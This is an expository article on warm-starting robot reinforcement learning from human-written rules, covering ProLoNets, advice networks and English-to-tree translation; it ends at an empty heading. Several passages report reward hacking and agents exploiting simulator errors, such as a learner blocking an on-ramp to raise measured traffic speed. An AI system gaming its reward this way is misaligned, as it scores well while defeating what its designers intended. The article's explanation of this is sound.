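# Human-AI policy specification: describing a robot's behaviour first and improving it by reinforcement learning

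## What it means to specify a policy and then train it

Human-AI policy specification is a way of teaching a robot in two steps. A person first describes how the robot should behave, and a computer turns the description into a working controller. The robot then practises, and reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error, adjusts the controller so that it performs better than one built from the description alone. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology introduced the name in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), but researchers in the 1990s were already building learning programs that took advice from people. Today language models write many of the starting controllers.

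### Reinforcement learning, with a taxi

Tambwekar and colleagues tried their procedure on a small simulated taxi job, which is simple enough to introduce the vocabulary. A taxi moves between an airport, a village and a city. The city always has passengers, but there may be traffic on the way. The village has no traffic, but the taxi may have to wait for a passenger. The taxi's state is its current location, the traffic towards the city and the waiting time in the village. Its actions are to drive to one of the places or to wait for a passenger.

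After each action the taxi receives a reward, which is a single number. Suppose the reward is 1 when the taxi brings a passenger to the airport and 0 the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the long-run total, usually in the form of the discounted return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less than early ones. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the size of this effect. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84, so a quicker trip scores slightly higher. With $\gamma$ at 0, only the next reward would count.

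A policy is a rule that gives the action for each state, or the probability of each action. "Go to the village when traffic is heavy, otherwise go to the city" is a policy, and so is choosing between them by tossing a coin. Suppose the taxi is at the airport, traffic is heavy, and the job ends with the first delivery, which takes 15 steps through the village or 17 through the city. A taxi that tosses a coin will collect 0.86 half the time and 0.84 the other half, for an average of 0.85. That average is the value of the state, and a learned function that estimates it for every state is a value function, or critic. The value depends on the policy, so if the taxi always chose the village, the value of the same state would be 0.86.

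Tambwekar and colleagues use a policy-gradient method, which improves the policy directly. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, for instance the weights of a neural network. The taxi completes a run of $T$ steps, and every decision in the run then contributes to one update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1}\,\bigl(G_k - V(s_k)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

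The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action $a_k$ more probable in state $s_k$. The bracket measures how much better the outcome was than the critic $V$ predicted. A positive bracket makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The step size $\eta$ sets how far the parameters move, and the power of $\gamma$ gives later decisions less weight.

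In the example, a taxi happens to pick the village and gets 0.86, and the critic had predicted 0.85. If one parameter sets the probability of this choice through a sigmoid and $\eta$ is 1, the probability of picking the village rises from 0.5 to about 0.501.

### Why starting from nothing is slow, and costly on a robot

Steps of that size are one reason reinforcement learning needs so much practice, and noise is another. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* course notes explain that the return from a single run is a poor guide to how good each action was, because the method may credit a reward to many earlier actions that had nothing to do with it. Averaging helps, but it requires collecting many runs.

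Learning is hardest at the start, when the untrained policy acts more or less at random. If it never reaches a reward, every return is 0, the critic learns to predict 0, and the update changes nothing. In *Incorporating domain knowledge into reinforcement learning*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wu (2026) points out that the most obvious reward functions are often sparse, meaning that few combinations of state and action earn a reward. A robot that chooses at random among four options at each step, and earns a reward only after ten correct choices in a row, will succeed about once in a million attempts.

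A simulated taxi can easily make a million attempts. On a physical robot, every attempt takes time and wears the machine, and somebody or something has to reset the scene afterwards, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a walking robot built for this kind of research, reports that the robot gradually wore holes in its feet while learning. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) adds human attention to these demands, and argues that earlier methods for choosing what a robot should practise next never considered the full physical burden of an attempt. For robots that handle objects, *WorldSample* (2026) calls the demands of physical trial and error the fundamental bottleneck.

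Robots can still learn from scratch. *Physical AI* describes a four-legged robot that learned to right itself, stand and walk in one hour by building a predictive model from its real experience and practising inside it. Another project trained a walking policy on thousands of simulated robots at once, then moved it to hardware. Simulators are imperfect, though, and *The Open Ant* describes early policies that exploited simulator errors instead of learning movements that would work on the real machine.

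Developers tend to give more complicated robots something to start learning from. *SLAC* (2025) looks at robots that both drive around and handle objects, and finds only a few cases where such a robot learned by trial and error in the real world. In those cases, developers often supplied hand-made movement patterns, demonstrations or both. Policy specification also provides a warm start, which means that reinforcement learning begins from existing knowledge instead of random parameters.

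### The two steps

The final version of the Georgia Tech paper, from May 2023, calls the two steps policy specification and policy optimisation. Policy specification is "humans specifying the behavior they would like their companion robot to accomplish". Policy optimisation is "the robot applying reinforcement learning to improve the initial policy".

To specify a policy for the taxi, a person writes a paragraph describing the whole job. These paragraphs average about 81 words, whereas earlier language datasets of this type mostly held single commands. A translation model turns the paragraph into a decision tree, which the person can inspect and correct before training begins. The tree sets the structure and starting weights of a neural network, and policy optimisation then trains the network with a policy-gradient method.

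Tambwekar and colleagues separate specifying a policy from training it because people have limited mental capacity and may specify a policy that is good but not the best possible. Consistent with this, taxi policies that began from a written description earned a reward of about 4.0 over the first 100 runs and 8.8 over their best 100, so training supplied more than half of the final reward. A standard neural network began at 0.8 and reached 8.2. Only about 0.6 of the head start can be credited to the description, because a network with the same tree-like design but random weights already earned 3.5 at the start. Even that may be too high, since the figures for descriptions average only the best five of 10 to 15 trees.

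An earlier version of the paper included a third step, in which the system explains the trained policy to the user, and a study of how well people could use different forms of explanation. The final version leaves that step out of the definition. Developers can still turn the trained network back into an ordinary, readable decision tree, which is called discretisation.

### How specification differs from rewards, demonstrations, ratings and goals

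A policy specification pairs situations with actions. Other ways of influencing a learning robot require different knowledge from the person.

| What the person gives | Example from the taxi job | What the person must know | What remains for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specification | "If traffic is heavy, go to the village, unless the wait there is long" | A workable action for each kind of situation | Improving on those choices, given a reward |
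| Reward | 1 point per passenger delivered | How to score outcomes so that a high score means good work | The entire behaviour |
| Demonstrations | Recordings of a good driver's trips | How to do the job, though not how to put it into words | The pattern behind the actions, and what to do where the recordings are silent |
| Ratings | "That trip was good, this one was bad" | How to recognise good work on sight | Behaviour worth rating, and the standard behind the ratings |
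| Goal or constraint | "Get a passenger to the airport"; "never exceed the speed limit" | What counts as success, or what is off limits | How to reach the goal, or what to do within the limits |

Instructions written in plain English can belong to different rows. "Get the passenger to the airport quickly" states a goal, while "if traffic is heavy, try the village" names an action for a situation.

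A person can write a reward without knowing how to do the job, but the learner may find unintended ways to score highly. In Wu's driving examples, a system rewarded for average traffic speed can learn to block the on-ramp, and a car that earns a point for centring itself in its lane can learn to drift out and come back repeatedly. Researchers call this reward hacking. Building knowledge of how to do the job into the reward can make things worse. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may capture many of them and lose the game. It is safer to put such knowledge in the starting policy, because training can correct it where it is wrong.

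Demonstrations are a closer alternative to decision rules, but Wu distinguishes the two by their mathematical form. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, whereas a rule assigns an action, or a set of probabilities, to every state. A recording covers only the states the demonstrator passed through. This is a problem for behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy recorded actions. A small error can take the robot into a state missing from the recordings, where it is likely to make a larger error. A rule like "if the wait is long, leave" also covers the rare cases, with no extra effort.

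In *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, which Tambwekar and colleagues extend to ordinary language, Silva and Gombolay (2019) emphasise that the person does not have to demonstrate the behaviour in all possible states or label actions as good or bad. They also argue that imitation needs large datasets or tedious labelling, but that argument has weakened since. *Physical AI* describes a system that starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations, with a person occasionally stepping in during training, and *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the number to one.

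People can also do many things they cannot state as rules, such as tying a shoelace. Rules also need conditions to test, and Silva and Gombolay limit their method to a fixed set of actions and to states whose parts mean something to a person. "If traffic is heavy" works because the taxi's state includes a traffic reading. A robot arm that receives only camera pixels has no comparable reading to use in a rule unless somebody first builds the detectors. Specification suits decisions that depend on a few facts people can name. For dexterous handling, demonstrations are probably the better choice.

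Ratings require the least from the person, who only has to recognise good work. But the robot must act before anyone can rate it, so ratings alone do not remove the random early phase.

A goal is a reward in another form. In the standard formulation, set out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is 1 if the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise, which makes it very sparse. A softer variant uses a model to compare a camera image with a sentence and gives a higher reward the better they match. Constraints rule out actions. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* describes safety shields that filter out hazardous actions before the robot can carry them out. Such a shield can keep a taxi from crashing, but it doesn't specify where to find passengers.

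### Two hard cases

A controller that an engineer writes by hand is a policy specification, because it states what to do in each situation. If the engineer installs the controller and leaves it alone, there is specification without optimisation. If reinforcement learning starts from the controller, both steps are present, and the only difference from the taxi case is that an expert writes the specification and no translation from English is necessary. Half of the evidence in Silva and Gombolay is of this type. One of the paper's authors wrote the starting rules for two standard control tasks and for the video game StarCraft II, and untrained participants wrote them only in a separate study.

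A less obvious version leaves the controller unchanged and trains a correction, called a residual policy, that the robot adds to the controller's output. Wu gives the example of a learned adjustment to the Intelligent Driver Model, an existing decision rule for driving. If the correction starts at zero, the robot initially behaves exactly as the engineer specified, and training improves its behaviour from there. This is specification followed by optimisation if we judge by behaviour, which seems more sensible than judging by which parameters the training algorithm changes.

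Advice given during training is harder to classify. Suppose a person sees the half-trained taxi sit in the village for a long time and tells it, "If the wait is long, drive to the city." Like a line of a specification, this sentence pairs a situation with an action, whereas "that was a bad trip" would be a rating and taking the wheel would be a demonstration. But it does not fit the definition from Georgia Tech, in which the specification supplies the initial policy. It covers only one situation, it responds to what the robot has already learned, and somebody has to merge it with parameters that training has already changed. The advice-taking programs of the 1990s accepted such statements at any point. One way to include them in the definition is to treat the merged policy as a new initial policy, which works as long as training resumes from it.

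### The reward is still needed

Describing a robot's behaviour does not remove the need to design a reward. In the procedure of Tambwekar and colleagues, policy optimisation requires "a user-defined task completion signal (i.e., a reward function)". In their experiments, however, the users did not define the reward, which was part of the simulated task. The participants, recruited online, saw pictures of the tasks and specified policies. In the second task, driving on a highway, the car earned reward for travelling fast and safely and lost it for crashing. The experiments therefore show that novices can supply a starting policy when experts have already supplied the reward, but they do not show how a novice at home would manage without the experts.

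Someone training a physical robot must also provide a way to measure the reward. A simulator automatically records that a passenger has arrived, but a real taxi needs a sensor and a program to detect it. *Physical AI* includes automated rewards in its list of what efficient real-world learning depends on.

The reward matters so much, even when the description is excellent, because the update formula has no term for what the person asked for. It contains only rewards, through $G$, and predictions of reward, through $V$. The description sets the initial value of $\theta$, and unless the developers add something to the formula, the reward alone drives every later change. Suppose the person sent the taxi to the village partly because they like quiet roads. If the reward counts only deliveries, training may well undo that part of the request.

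A specification does allow a simpler reward. If the starting policy already delivers a passenger in one run out of five, rewarding success alone is enough for learning to begin. The developer can then leave out extra rewards for intermediate steps, which create further opportunities for exploits. The reward for success still has to be right. A car that starts with a courteous merging rule would have to move further from its initial behaviour before it discovered that blocking the on-ramp earns more reward, but nothing in the update would prevent that.

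## Writing a person's rules into a neural network

Reinforcement learning adjusts numbers, so a person's rules have to become numbers before training can begin. An ordinary neural network has no obvious place for a rule such as "if traffic is heavy, go to the village", because no single weight stands for traffic or for the village. The usual solution is to build some or all of the network around the rules, so that each rule has its own weights, which training can then change like any others.

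### Advice as extra units in an existing network

Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, wrote a person's rules into a neural network that was learning to play a small video game. Gustafson (2000), in *Paper Review #5*, describes the game as a seven-by-seven grid on which the player collects rewards, avoids obstacles and flees enemies. A run ends after 500 steps, or earlier if an enemy captures the player. At each step the player can move or push in one of four directions, or do nothing.

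The program used Q-learning, which learns a value for each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. The value $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. When an action earns reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, Q-learning moves the estimate towards what the player has just found out:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

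Maclin and Shavlik used a neural network to produce these estimates. Its inputs describe the player's surroundings, and it has one output per action.

A person watching the game can offer advice at any time, in a simple programming language. *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a lecture on the 1994 paper, gives two examples. If an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, the player should move east and then north. If the player is surrounded, has an enemy nearby and can push east, it should keep pushing and moving east until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded.

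A compiler turns each piece of advice into new hidden units, which sit between the network's inputs and its outputs. Suppose $u$ is 1 when an enemy is near to the west, $v$ is 1 when an obstacle is near to the north, and both are otherwise 0. A unit that detects the combination could be:

$$h = \sigma(4u + 4v - 6), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both conditions hold, $h$ is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. If only one holds, $h$ is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. A positive connection from this unit to the output for moving east then raises the estimated value of that move when both conditions hold, so the player becomes more likely to make it.

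"Move east and then north" also requires memory. The compiler provides it by feeding the network two facts about the previous step: whether the plan had started and whether the player moved east. Together they activate another unit, which favours moving north. Loops work similarly.

Nothing checks whether the advice is good. If the advice raises the estimated value of moving east and the player then earns little reward by doing so, the Q-learning update will lower the estimate again. Maclin and Shavlik relied on this process to correct bad advice.

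To measure the effect of good advice, they trained players for 1,000 runs, added one of four sets of advice, and trained for another 2,000. Players without advice trained for all 3,000. Nandivada's lecture reproduces the results:

| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies eliminated | Rewards collected | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
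| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Every set of advice raised the total reward, by between 30% and 52%. The more specialised advice also helped most with its particular task. Players with advice on eliminating enemies eliminated nearly three times as many as players without advice, and players with advice about being surrounded survived the longest. Giving the advice at the start, after 1,000 runs or after 2,000 made little difference to the final reward. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), Maclin and Shavlik added that a later piece of advice can bring further gains, and that their method outperforms a naive way of using the same advice.

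Gustafson objected that the experiments do not make clear how advice reduces training, since the added units also need training. The advised networks did earn more reward for the same number of runs, which is much of what a developer wants. But they were also larger, so some of the gain could have come from the extra units instead of the advice in them. A fairer comparison would include a network with the same number of extra units but random weights.

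### A decision tree with smooth tests

Maclin and Shavlik's advice fills in part of a value function, and the rest of the network still has to learn from scratch. Silva and Gombolay instead build the entire initial policy from a person's rules, using networks they call ProLoNets (Propositional Logic Nets). A ProLoNet is a differentiable decision tree, which uses smooth probabilities in place of yes-or-no tests.

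An ordinary decision tree begins with a state check, such as "is traffic heavy?", and follows one branch for yes and the other for no. More checks may follow, until the path ends at a leaf, which specifies an action. Such a tree works as a policy, but gradient-based training cannot improve it. If "heavy" means more than 50 cars and the road has 70, raising the threshold to 51 does not change what the taxi does. The gradient is therefore zero, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to move the threshold.

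In a ProLoNet, each decision node $n$ produces a number between 0 and 1:

$$D_n = \sigma\bigl[\alpha\,(\mathbf{w}_n^{\top}\mathbf{x} - c_n)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of numbers that describes the state, such as the number of cars and the waiting time. The weights $\mathbf{w}_n$ select the feature to check, and $c_n$ is the threshold, which Silva and Gombolay call the comparator. $D_n$ is close to 1 when the feature is far above the threshold, close to 0 when it is far below, and exactly 0.5 at the threshold.

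The parameter $\alpha$ sets how sharp the test is. With a feature 2 units above its threshold, $D_n$ is 0.55 if $\alpha$ is 0.1, 0.88 if $\alpha$ is 1, and 0.99995 if $\alpha$ is 5. At $\alpha = 0$, every node outputs 0.5 whatever the state. A low value makes the robot try actions the person did not recommend, which helps exploration but makes the specified policy less faithful to the rules. A high value makes training harder because a nearly vertical step has almost no gradient on either side. In the same example, raising the threshold by 0.1 lowers $D_n$ from 0.88 to 0.87 when $\alpha$ is 1, but by only 0.00003 when $\alpha$ is 5. Silva and Gombolay start $\alpha$ at 1 in every task and adjust it during training.

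The network then calculates how much each leaf should count. It multiplies the node values along the path to the leaf, using $D_n$ where the check should be true and $1 - D_n$ where it should be false:

$$p_i = \prod_{n \in \text{true}(i)} D_n \prod_{n \in \text{false}(i)} (1 - D_n)$$

Each leaf holds a list of weights $\mathbf{l}_i$, one for each action. The output is the sum of these lists, each multiplied by its path probability:

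$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{l}_i$$

One taxi rule is "if traffic is heavy, go to the village, unless the wait there is long; otherwise go to the city". If the traffic node outputs 0.9 and the waiting node outputs 0.2, the path for heavy traffic and a long wait has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and leads to the city. The path for heavy traffic and a short wait has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and leads to the village. The path for light traffic has the remaining probability of 0.1 and leads to the city. The output is 0.72 for the village and 0.28 for the city. With the same node values, an ordinary decision tree would always send the taxi to the village.

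### From rules to parameters

The program that fills in the starting parameters is short. It takes the person's rules, the number of features in the state and the number of available actions, and proceeds as follows:

1. Create three empty collections: $W$ for weights, $C$ for comparators and $L$ for leaves.
2. Go through the rules one at a time. If the rule is a state check, find the position of its feature in the state. Make a list of zeros as long as the state, put a 1 in that position, and add the list to $W$. Add the comparison value to $C$.
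3. If the rule is an action, find its position among the available actions. Make a list of zeros with one entry per action, put a 1 in that position, and add the list to $L$.
4. When no rules remain, return $W$, $C$ and $L$.

The program also needs the shape of the tree, so each leaf stores which checks must be true and which must be false to reach it. A "less than" check needs no special treatment, because swapping the two branches of a "greater than" check has the same effect.

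These steps produce checks on single features, but the formula also allows checks that combine features, and the expert rules include some. In the code that Silva released, one rule for StarCraft II tests whether two soldiers are more than 3.5 units apart from east to west, using a weight of 1 on one soldier's position and −1 on the other's. A rule for landing a spacecraft adds the readings from the two sensors that detect whether its legs are on the ground, and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.2.

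After enough training updates, a node that began as a check on position may respond to a mixture of position, speed and angle. This makes the policy more flexible than the original tree but harder to read, and developers have to discretise the network if they want a plain tree again.

The person supplies actions but no predictions of reward, so Silva and Gombolay start the critic as a copy of the policy network. Its first outputs are therefore preferences among actions, and it has to learn to predict the reward from each action while the policy is already changing.

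### The cart-pole example

Silva and Gombolay illustrate the procedure with cart pole, a standard control task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The four state features are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. A person might say that the cart should move left if it is right of centre, and right otherwise.

The state check concerns the first feature, so the weights are [1, 0, 0, 0]. The centre is at 0, so the comparator is 0. The leaf for "move left" is [1, 0] and the leaf for "move right" is [0, 1]. If the state is [2, 1, 0, 3], the node multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and subtracts the comparator, which gives 2. With $\alpha$ at 1, its value is:

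$$D_0 = \sigma(2) = 0.88$$

The output is 0.88 × [1, 0] + 0.12 × [0, 1], or [0.88, 0.12], so the cart in the example moves left with probability 0.88.

However, the main text also describes a final softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Applied to [0.88, 0.12], it gives about [0.68, 0.32]. The appendix repeats the example and lists the steps of the calculation, but neither includes a softmax. Silva's code does include one, so a network built with that code would move left with probability of about 0.68.

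The difference affects how closely the robot follows its instructions. Before training, the output for an action cannot exceed 1, even if every check points to it with complete certainty. The softmax then gives that action a probability of at most 0.73 when there are two actions and 0.48 when there are four. With the 44 actions in the full StarCraft II game, the limit would be only 0.06, but the code samples only from the three most probable actions, which raises it to about 0.58. Training can raise the limit further by increasing the leaf weights.

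The units of the features matter too. A cart-pole run ends when the pole tilts by about 0.2 radians, so the angle is always small. If the pole leans by 0.1 radians and a rule says to push towards the lean, the node gives $\sigma(0.1)$, or 0.52. After the softmax, the cart pushes the right way 51% of the time, which is barely better than chance even though the rule is definite. Silva and Gombolay report that the longest run of an untrained ProLoNet in this task was about 80 steps, whereas a solved run lasts 500. They attribute this partly to the rules, which often fail to rescue a cart near the edge, but the soft tests would have hurt even excellent rules. A developer could sharpen the tests by rescaling the features or starting with a larger $\alpha$.

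### Growing the tree

A person who supplies three rules gets a network with three decision nodes, which may be too few to represent the best policy, so Silva and Gombolay let the tree grow during training.

The program keeps two versions of the policy. The shallow version starts as the person's tree and chooses all the actions. The deeper version replaces each leaf with a new decision node and two new leaves, all with random parameters. After each run, the program trains both versions on the same experience. It then compares each leaf $l$ of the shallow tree with the two leaves, $l_1$ and $l_2$, that replace it in the deeper tree, and adopts the replacement if:

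$$H(l) > H(l_1) + H(l_2) + \epsilon, \qquad H(l) = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

$H$ is the entropy of a leaf, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the actions, and $p_a$ is the probability the leaf gives to action $a$. A leaf that always picks the same action has entropy 0. High entropy in the old leaf and low entropy in the new leaves suggests that the extra check makes a useful distinction. The program then copies the new node and leaves into the shallow tree and adds another random layer below them in the deeper tree.

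In the cart-pole illustration, the old leaf is [0.5, 0.5], which favours neither direction, and the new leaves are [0.9, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.9]. Silva and Gombolay write that the tree would grow here, but it would not with the margin $\epsilon$ of 0.1 that they used in the experiments. The old leaf's entropy is 0.69, while the new leaves' entropies add up to 0.65, or 0.75 with the margin. New leaves of [0.92, 0.08] and [0.08, 0.92] would pass. The test is strict because it adds the two new entropies instead of averaging them.

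It also measures decisiveness rather than reward, so two new leaves could strongly favour bad actions and still pass. The method depends on reinforcement learning having already made the new leaves decisive for good reasons.

### Four tasks with expert rules

For the main experiments, one of the authors wrote rules for four tasks. Cart pole was the easiest. In lunar lander, the player fires engines to land a small spacecraft gently. The rules first keep it upright and then control its falling speed near the ground. The other two tasks come from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight.

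Silva and Gombolay compared ProLoNets with a standard neural network, a network with memory, and a ProLoNet with random parameters. They also tested two other ways of using the expert's rules. LOKI first imitates the rules and then switches to reinforcement learning. DJINN, by Humbird, Peterson and McClarren, uses a decision tree to set a network's structure, but the network must learn the decision criteria from scratch.

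The expert rules made little difference in cart pole. Random trees of every size that Silva and Gombolay tried also solved it, which is unsurprising if the specified policy starts out choosing actions almost at random.

The rules mattered much more in a StarCraft II task called FindAndDefeatZerglings. The player controls three soldiers on a partly visible map and has three minutes to find and kill small enemies. The reward is 1 point for each kill and -1 for each soldier lost. Under the expert's rules, the soldiers stay together, attack the nearest enemy, and otherwise sweep around the edge of the map. The ProLoNet with these rules did well, whereas one with random parameters had a negative total reward. LOKI learned to play about as well as the rules it imitated but did not improve on them.

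Small changes to the rules had large effects on this task. With a tree of seven decision nodes, the soldiers spread out too much and quickly died. With 15 nodes, they spent more time moving than shooting, and the enemies overran them. The person therefore has to write rules that work reasonably well from the start, and adding more rules does not necessarily help.

The full game is harder still. The state has 193 features, mostly counts of units and buildings, and there are 44 actions such as "build pylon", a basic structure. The expert's rules deal with urgent matters like defence and idle workers first, then follow a build order, and attack once the army is large enough. Silva and Gombolay matched the agents against the game's built-in opponents:

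| Opponent | ProLoNet before training | ProLoNet after training | All other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

After 5,000 games, no other agent had beaten the easiest opponent. The standard network had about 232,000 weights and the ProLoNet started with only about 2,400 parameters, but size does not fully explain the result, because a randomly initialised ProLoNet also failed. Winning required the content of the rules as well as their structure, since DJINN had the same tree and won no games.

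A more likely explanation is that winning is a very sparse reward. An agent that wins one game in seven soon has some wins to learn from, whereas one that starts by acting randomly may never win.

Silva and Gombolay also protected the agent from harmful training. After each update, the program checked whether the agent's chance of winning had gone up. If it had fallen, the program restored the old parameters and collected new experience before the next update. This check is useful for an agent that wins sometimes, but it cannot distinguish good updates from bad ones if the agent always loses. There is no reported run of the ProLoNet without the rollback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on it. Silva and Gombolay noticed that larger starting trees often deteriorated quickly, so harmful updates seem to have been a real danger.

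The comparison with imitation is less convincing than it looks. The column for all other agents apparently includes the expert's rules played directly, without a network. If so, the rules never won a game, although a softened version won 14% before any training. Perhaps random choices helped the softened version out of situations where the strict rules got stuck, such as repeatedly ordering the same impossible building. If the strict rules did always lose, LOKI was imitating a losing teacher, and its failure is weak evidence of how imitation would do with a better one.

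The trained agent's 26% against the hard opponent is also far from mastery, and the game offers several stronger opponents. But the experiment does show that a short list of imperfect rules can make learning work on a task that otherwise provides no learning signal.

### What happens when the rules contain mistakes

Silva and Gombolay also tested the effect of errors by randomly reversing the signs of some starting parameters. Reversing a weight can turn "right of centre" into "left of centre", and reversing a leaf makes the recommended action less likely. They used error rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. The results are average cumulative rewards, in thousands:

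| Starting policy | Cart pole | Lunar lander | Zerglings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules, with growth | 449 ± 15 | 86 ± 33 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| Expert rules, without growth | 415 ± 27 | 49 ± 20 | 8.8 ± 1.5 |
| Random parameters | 401 ± 26 | 55 ± 19 | −1.3 ± 0.6 |
| 5% errors | 426 ± 30 | 50 ± 22 | 5.1 ± 1.1 |
| 10% errors | 369 ± 28 | 45 ± 22 | 5.9 ± 1.2 |
| 15% errors | 424 ± 29 | 45 ± 22 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |

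In lunar lander, an error rate of 5% appears to hurt performance badly. The reward falls from 86 to 50, slightly below a random tree's 55. Yet Silva and Gombolay conclude that the method is robust to flawed rules in this task and in cart pole.

Silva's instructions for running the code help to resolve the contradiction. The agents with errors use the version of the ProLoNet that cannot grow, so they should be compared with the expert rules without growth, which scored 49. Errors therefore made almost no difference in lunar lander. But a random tree that also could not grow did just as well as the correct rules, so there was no measurable benefit for errors to remove.

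The 86 comes from a tree that had expert rules and could also grow. Growth may have helped because it built on good rules, or the extra capacity alone may have been enough. A random tree that can grow would settle the question, but the table doesn't include one. Maclin and Shavlik's extra units raise the same problem, because the benefit of knowledge is not separated from the benefit of a larger network.

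The results also vary widely, and each average for the two control tasks comes from only five runs. The script for these tasks resets its random-number generators to the same seed before it builds each network. If the published results came from this script, all five "random" trees started with the same parameters, and all five runs at a given error level used the same pattern of errors. An unusually lucky or unlucky draw could then explain some of the differences between starting policies, such as the odd result that cart pole performance suffered at 10% errors but not at 15%.

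The Zerglings task is a much better test, because the correct rules clearly helped and growth added almost nothing. Errors in the rules reduced the reward by between a third and half, but starting from even the worst flawed rules was far better than starting from random parameters (4.1 against −1.3).

Random sign changes are a rather artificial kind of error, though. They are scattered through the tree, and the surrounding rules may compensate for them. A person who misunderstands the task is more likely to make consistent errors, such as sending all three soldiers in the wrong direction under every condition. Training would then have to undo several rules at once before the reward improved. The experiment does not test such errors.

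### What a tree of this kind cannot express

Silva and Gombolay leave continuous actions and unstructured inputs, such as camera images, to future work. The method doesn't handle continuous actions because each leaf is a list with one weight per action, which works for "left" and "right" but not for a steering angle that can take any value. A developer can divide the angle into a few fixed settings, but this makes control coarser.

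A ProLoNet also lacks memory. Its output depends only on the current state, so it cannot represent the rule "move east and then north" unless the state includes the previous move. The advice language of the 1990s could express such rules because its compiler created the memory that a plan needed.

The rules are only part of the human knowledge in these experiments. Before anyone could write ten lines of rules for StarCraft II, someone had to reduce the game to 193 meaningful features and thousands of possible commands to 44 sensible actions. All the agents in the comparison benefited from that work, so it does not explain why the ProLoNet won, but the need for it affects how easily the method transfers to a new robot. Even when Silva and Gombolay asked untrained people to write policies for drones that track wildfires, they supplied ready-made state checks, such as whether a fire is to the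 west, which the participants assembled into trees.

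## Turning a written description into a decision tree

The rules in Silva and Gombolay's experiments came from people who could lay them out as a decision tree. An expert can do this in code, and an untrained person can assemble ready-made checks on a screen, but both have to decide what happens on every branch. A tree with four levels can hold up to seven checks and eight actions. Tambwekar and colleagues argue that filling in a whole tree may be mentally demanding in complex tasks, and that novices may struggle with complicated interfaces or lose motivation. Their users therefore write a paragraph in English, and a program translates it into a tree.

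They accept that some people may prefer to build the tree directly, and they did not test which method works better. Tambwekar's (2024) dissertation, *Human-Centered Specification and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Interactions*, includes the same experiments and still leaves that comparison to future work.

### Advice in English for soccer players

An earlier paper, *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004), aimed to give a learning program advice in English. It used a simulated soccer exercise called keepaway, in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents in a 20-metre square. The player with the ball chooses whether to hold it or pass to a teammate. The players earn a fixed reward for each time step they keep the ball, so the value of an action is an estimate of how long they will keep it.

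One of the project's two parts was a translator from English into CLANG, a formal language for coaching teams in the robot soccer competition RoboCup. Given "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", the translator replaces "player 2 has the ball" with a formal condition and "pass to player 10" with a formal action. It then links the action to player 2 and attaches the condition. Kuhlmann and colleagues wrote English versions of 500 CLANG statements, and their program learned these replacement rules from the pairs. About a third of its translations of new sentences were completely correct, and most of the rest were largely correct.

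The other part used advice to influence learning. A separate component added 2 to the estimated value of any action the advice recommended and subtracted 2 from any it warned against. Suppose a player's learned estimates are 9 for holding the ball and 10 for passing. When no opponent is within 8 metres, advice to hold in that situation raises the value of holding to 11, so the player holds. If holding turns out badly, training lowers its learned estimate until the advice no longer changes the decision.

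Kuhlmann and colleagues tried four pieces of advice, with five training trials for each. Players kept the ball longer when the advice was to hold it while opponents were far away, or to pass to a teammate in an empty quarter of the field, but surprisingly they did not learn faster. Advice to pass along open lanes helped less, and a warning against passing along the edges did not help consistently.

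These experiments used advice written directly in CLANG, so they do not show how players would cope with the translator's mistakes. Players with two or more pieces of advice usually did worse than players with one, perhaps because conflicting recommendations cancelled each other out. An ordinary decision tree avoids such conflicts because every situation leads to exactly one action.

### Collecting descriptions and trees

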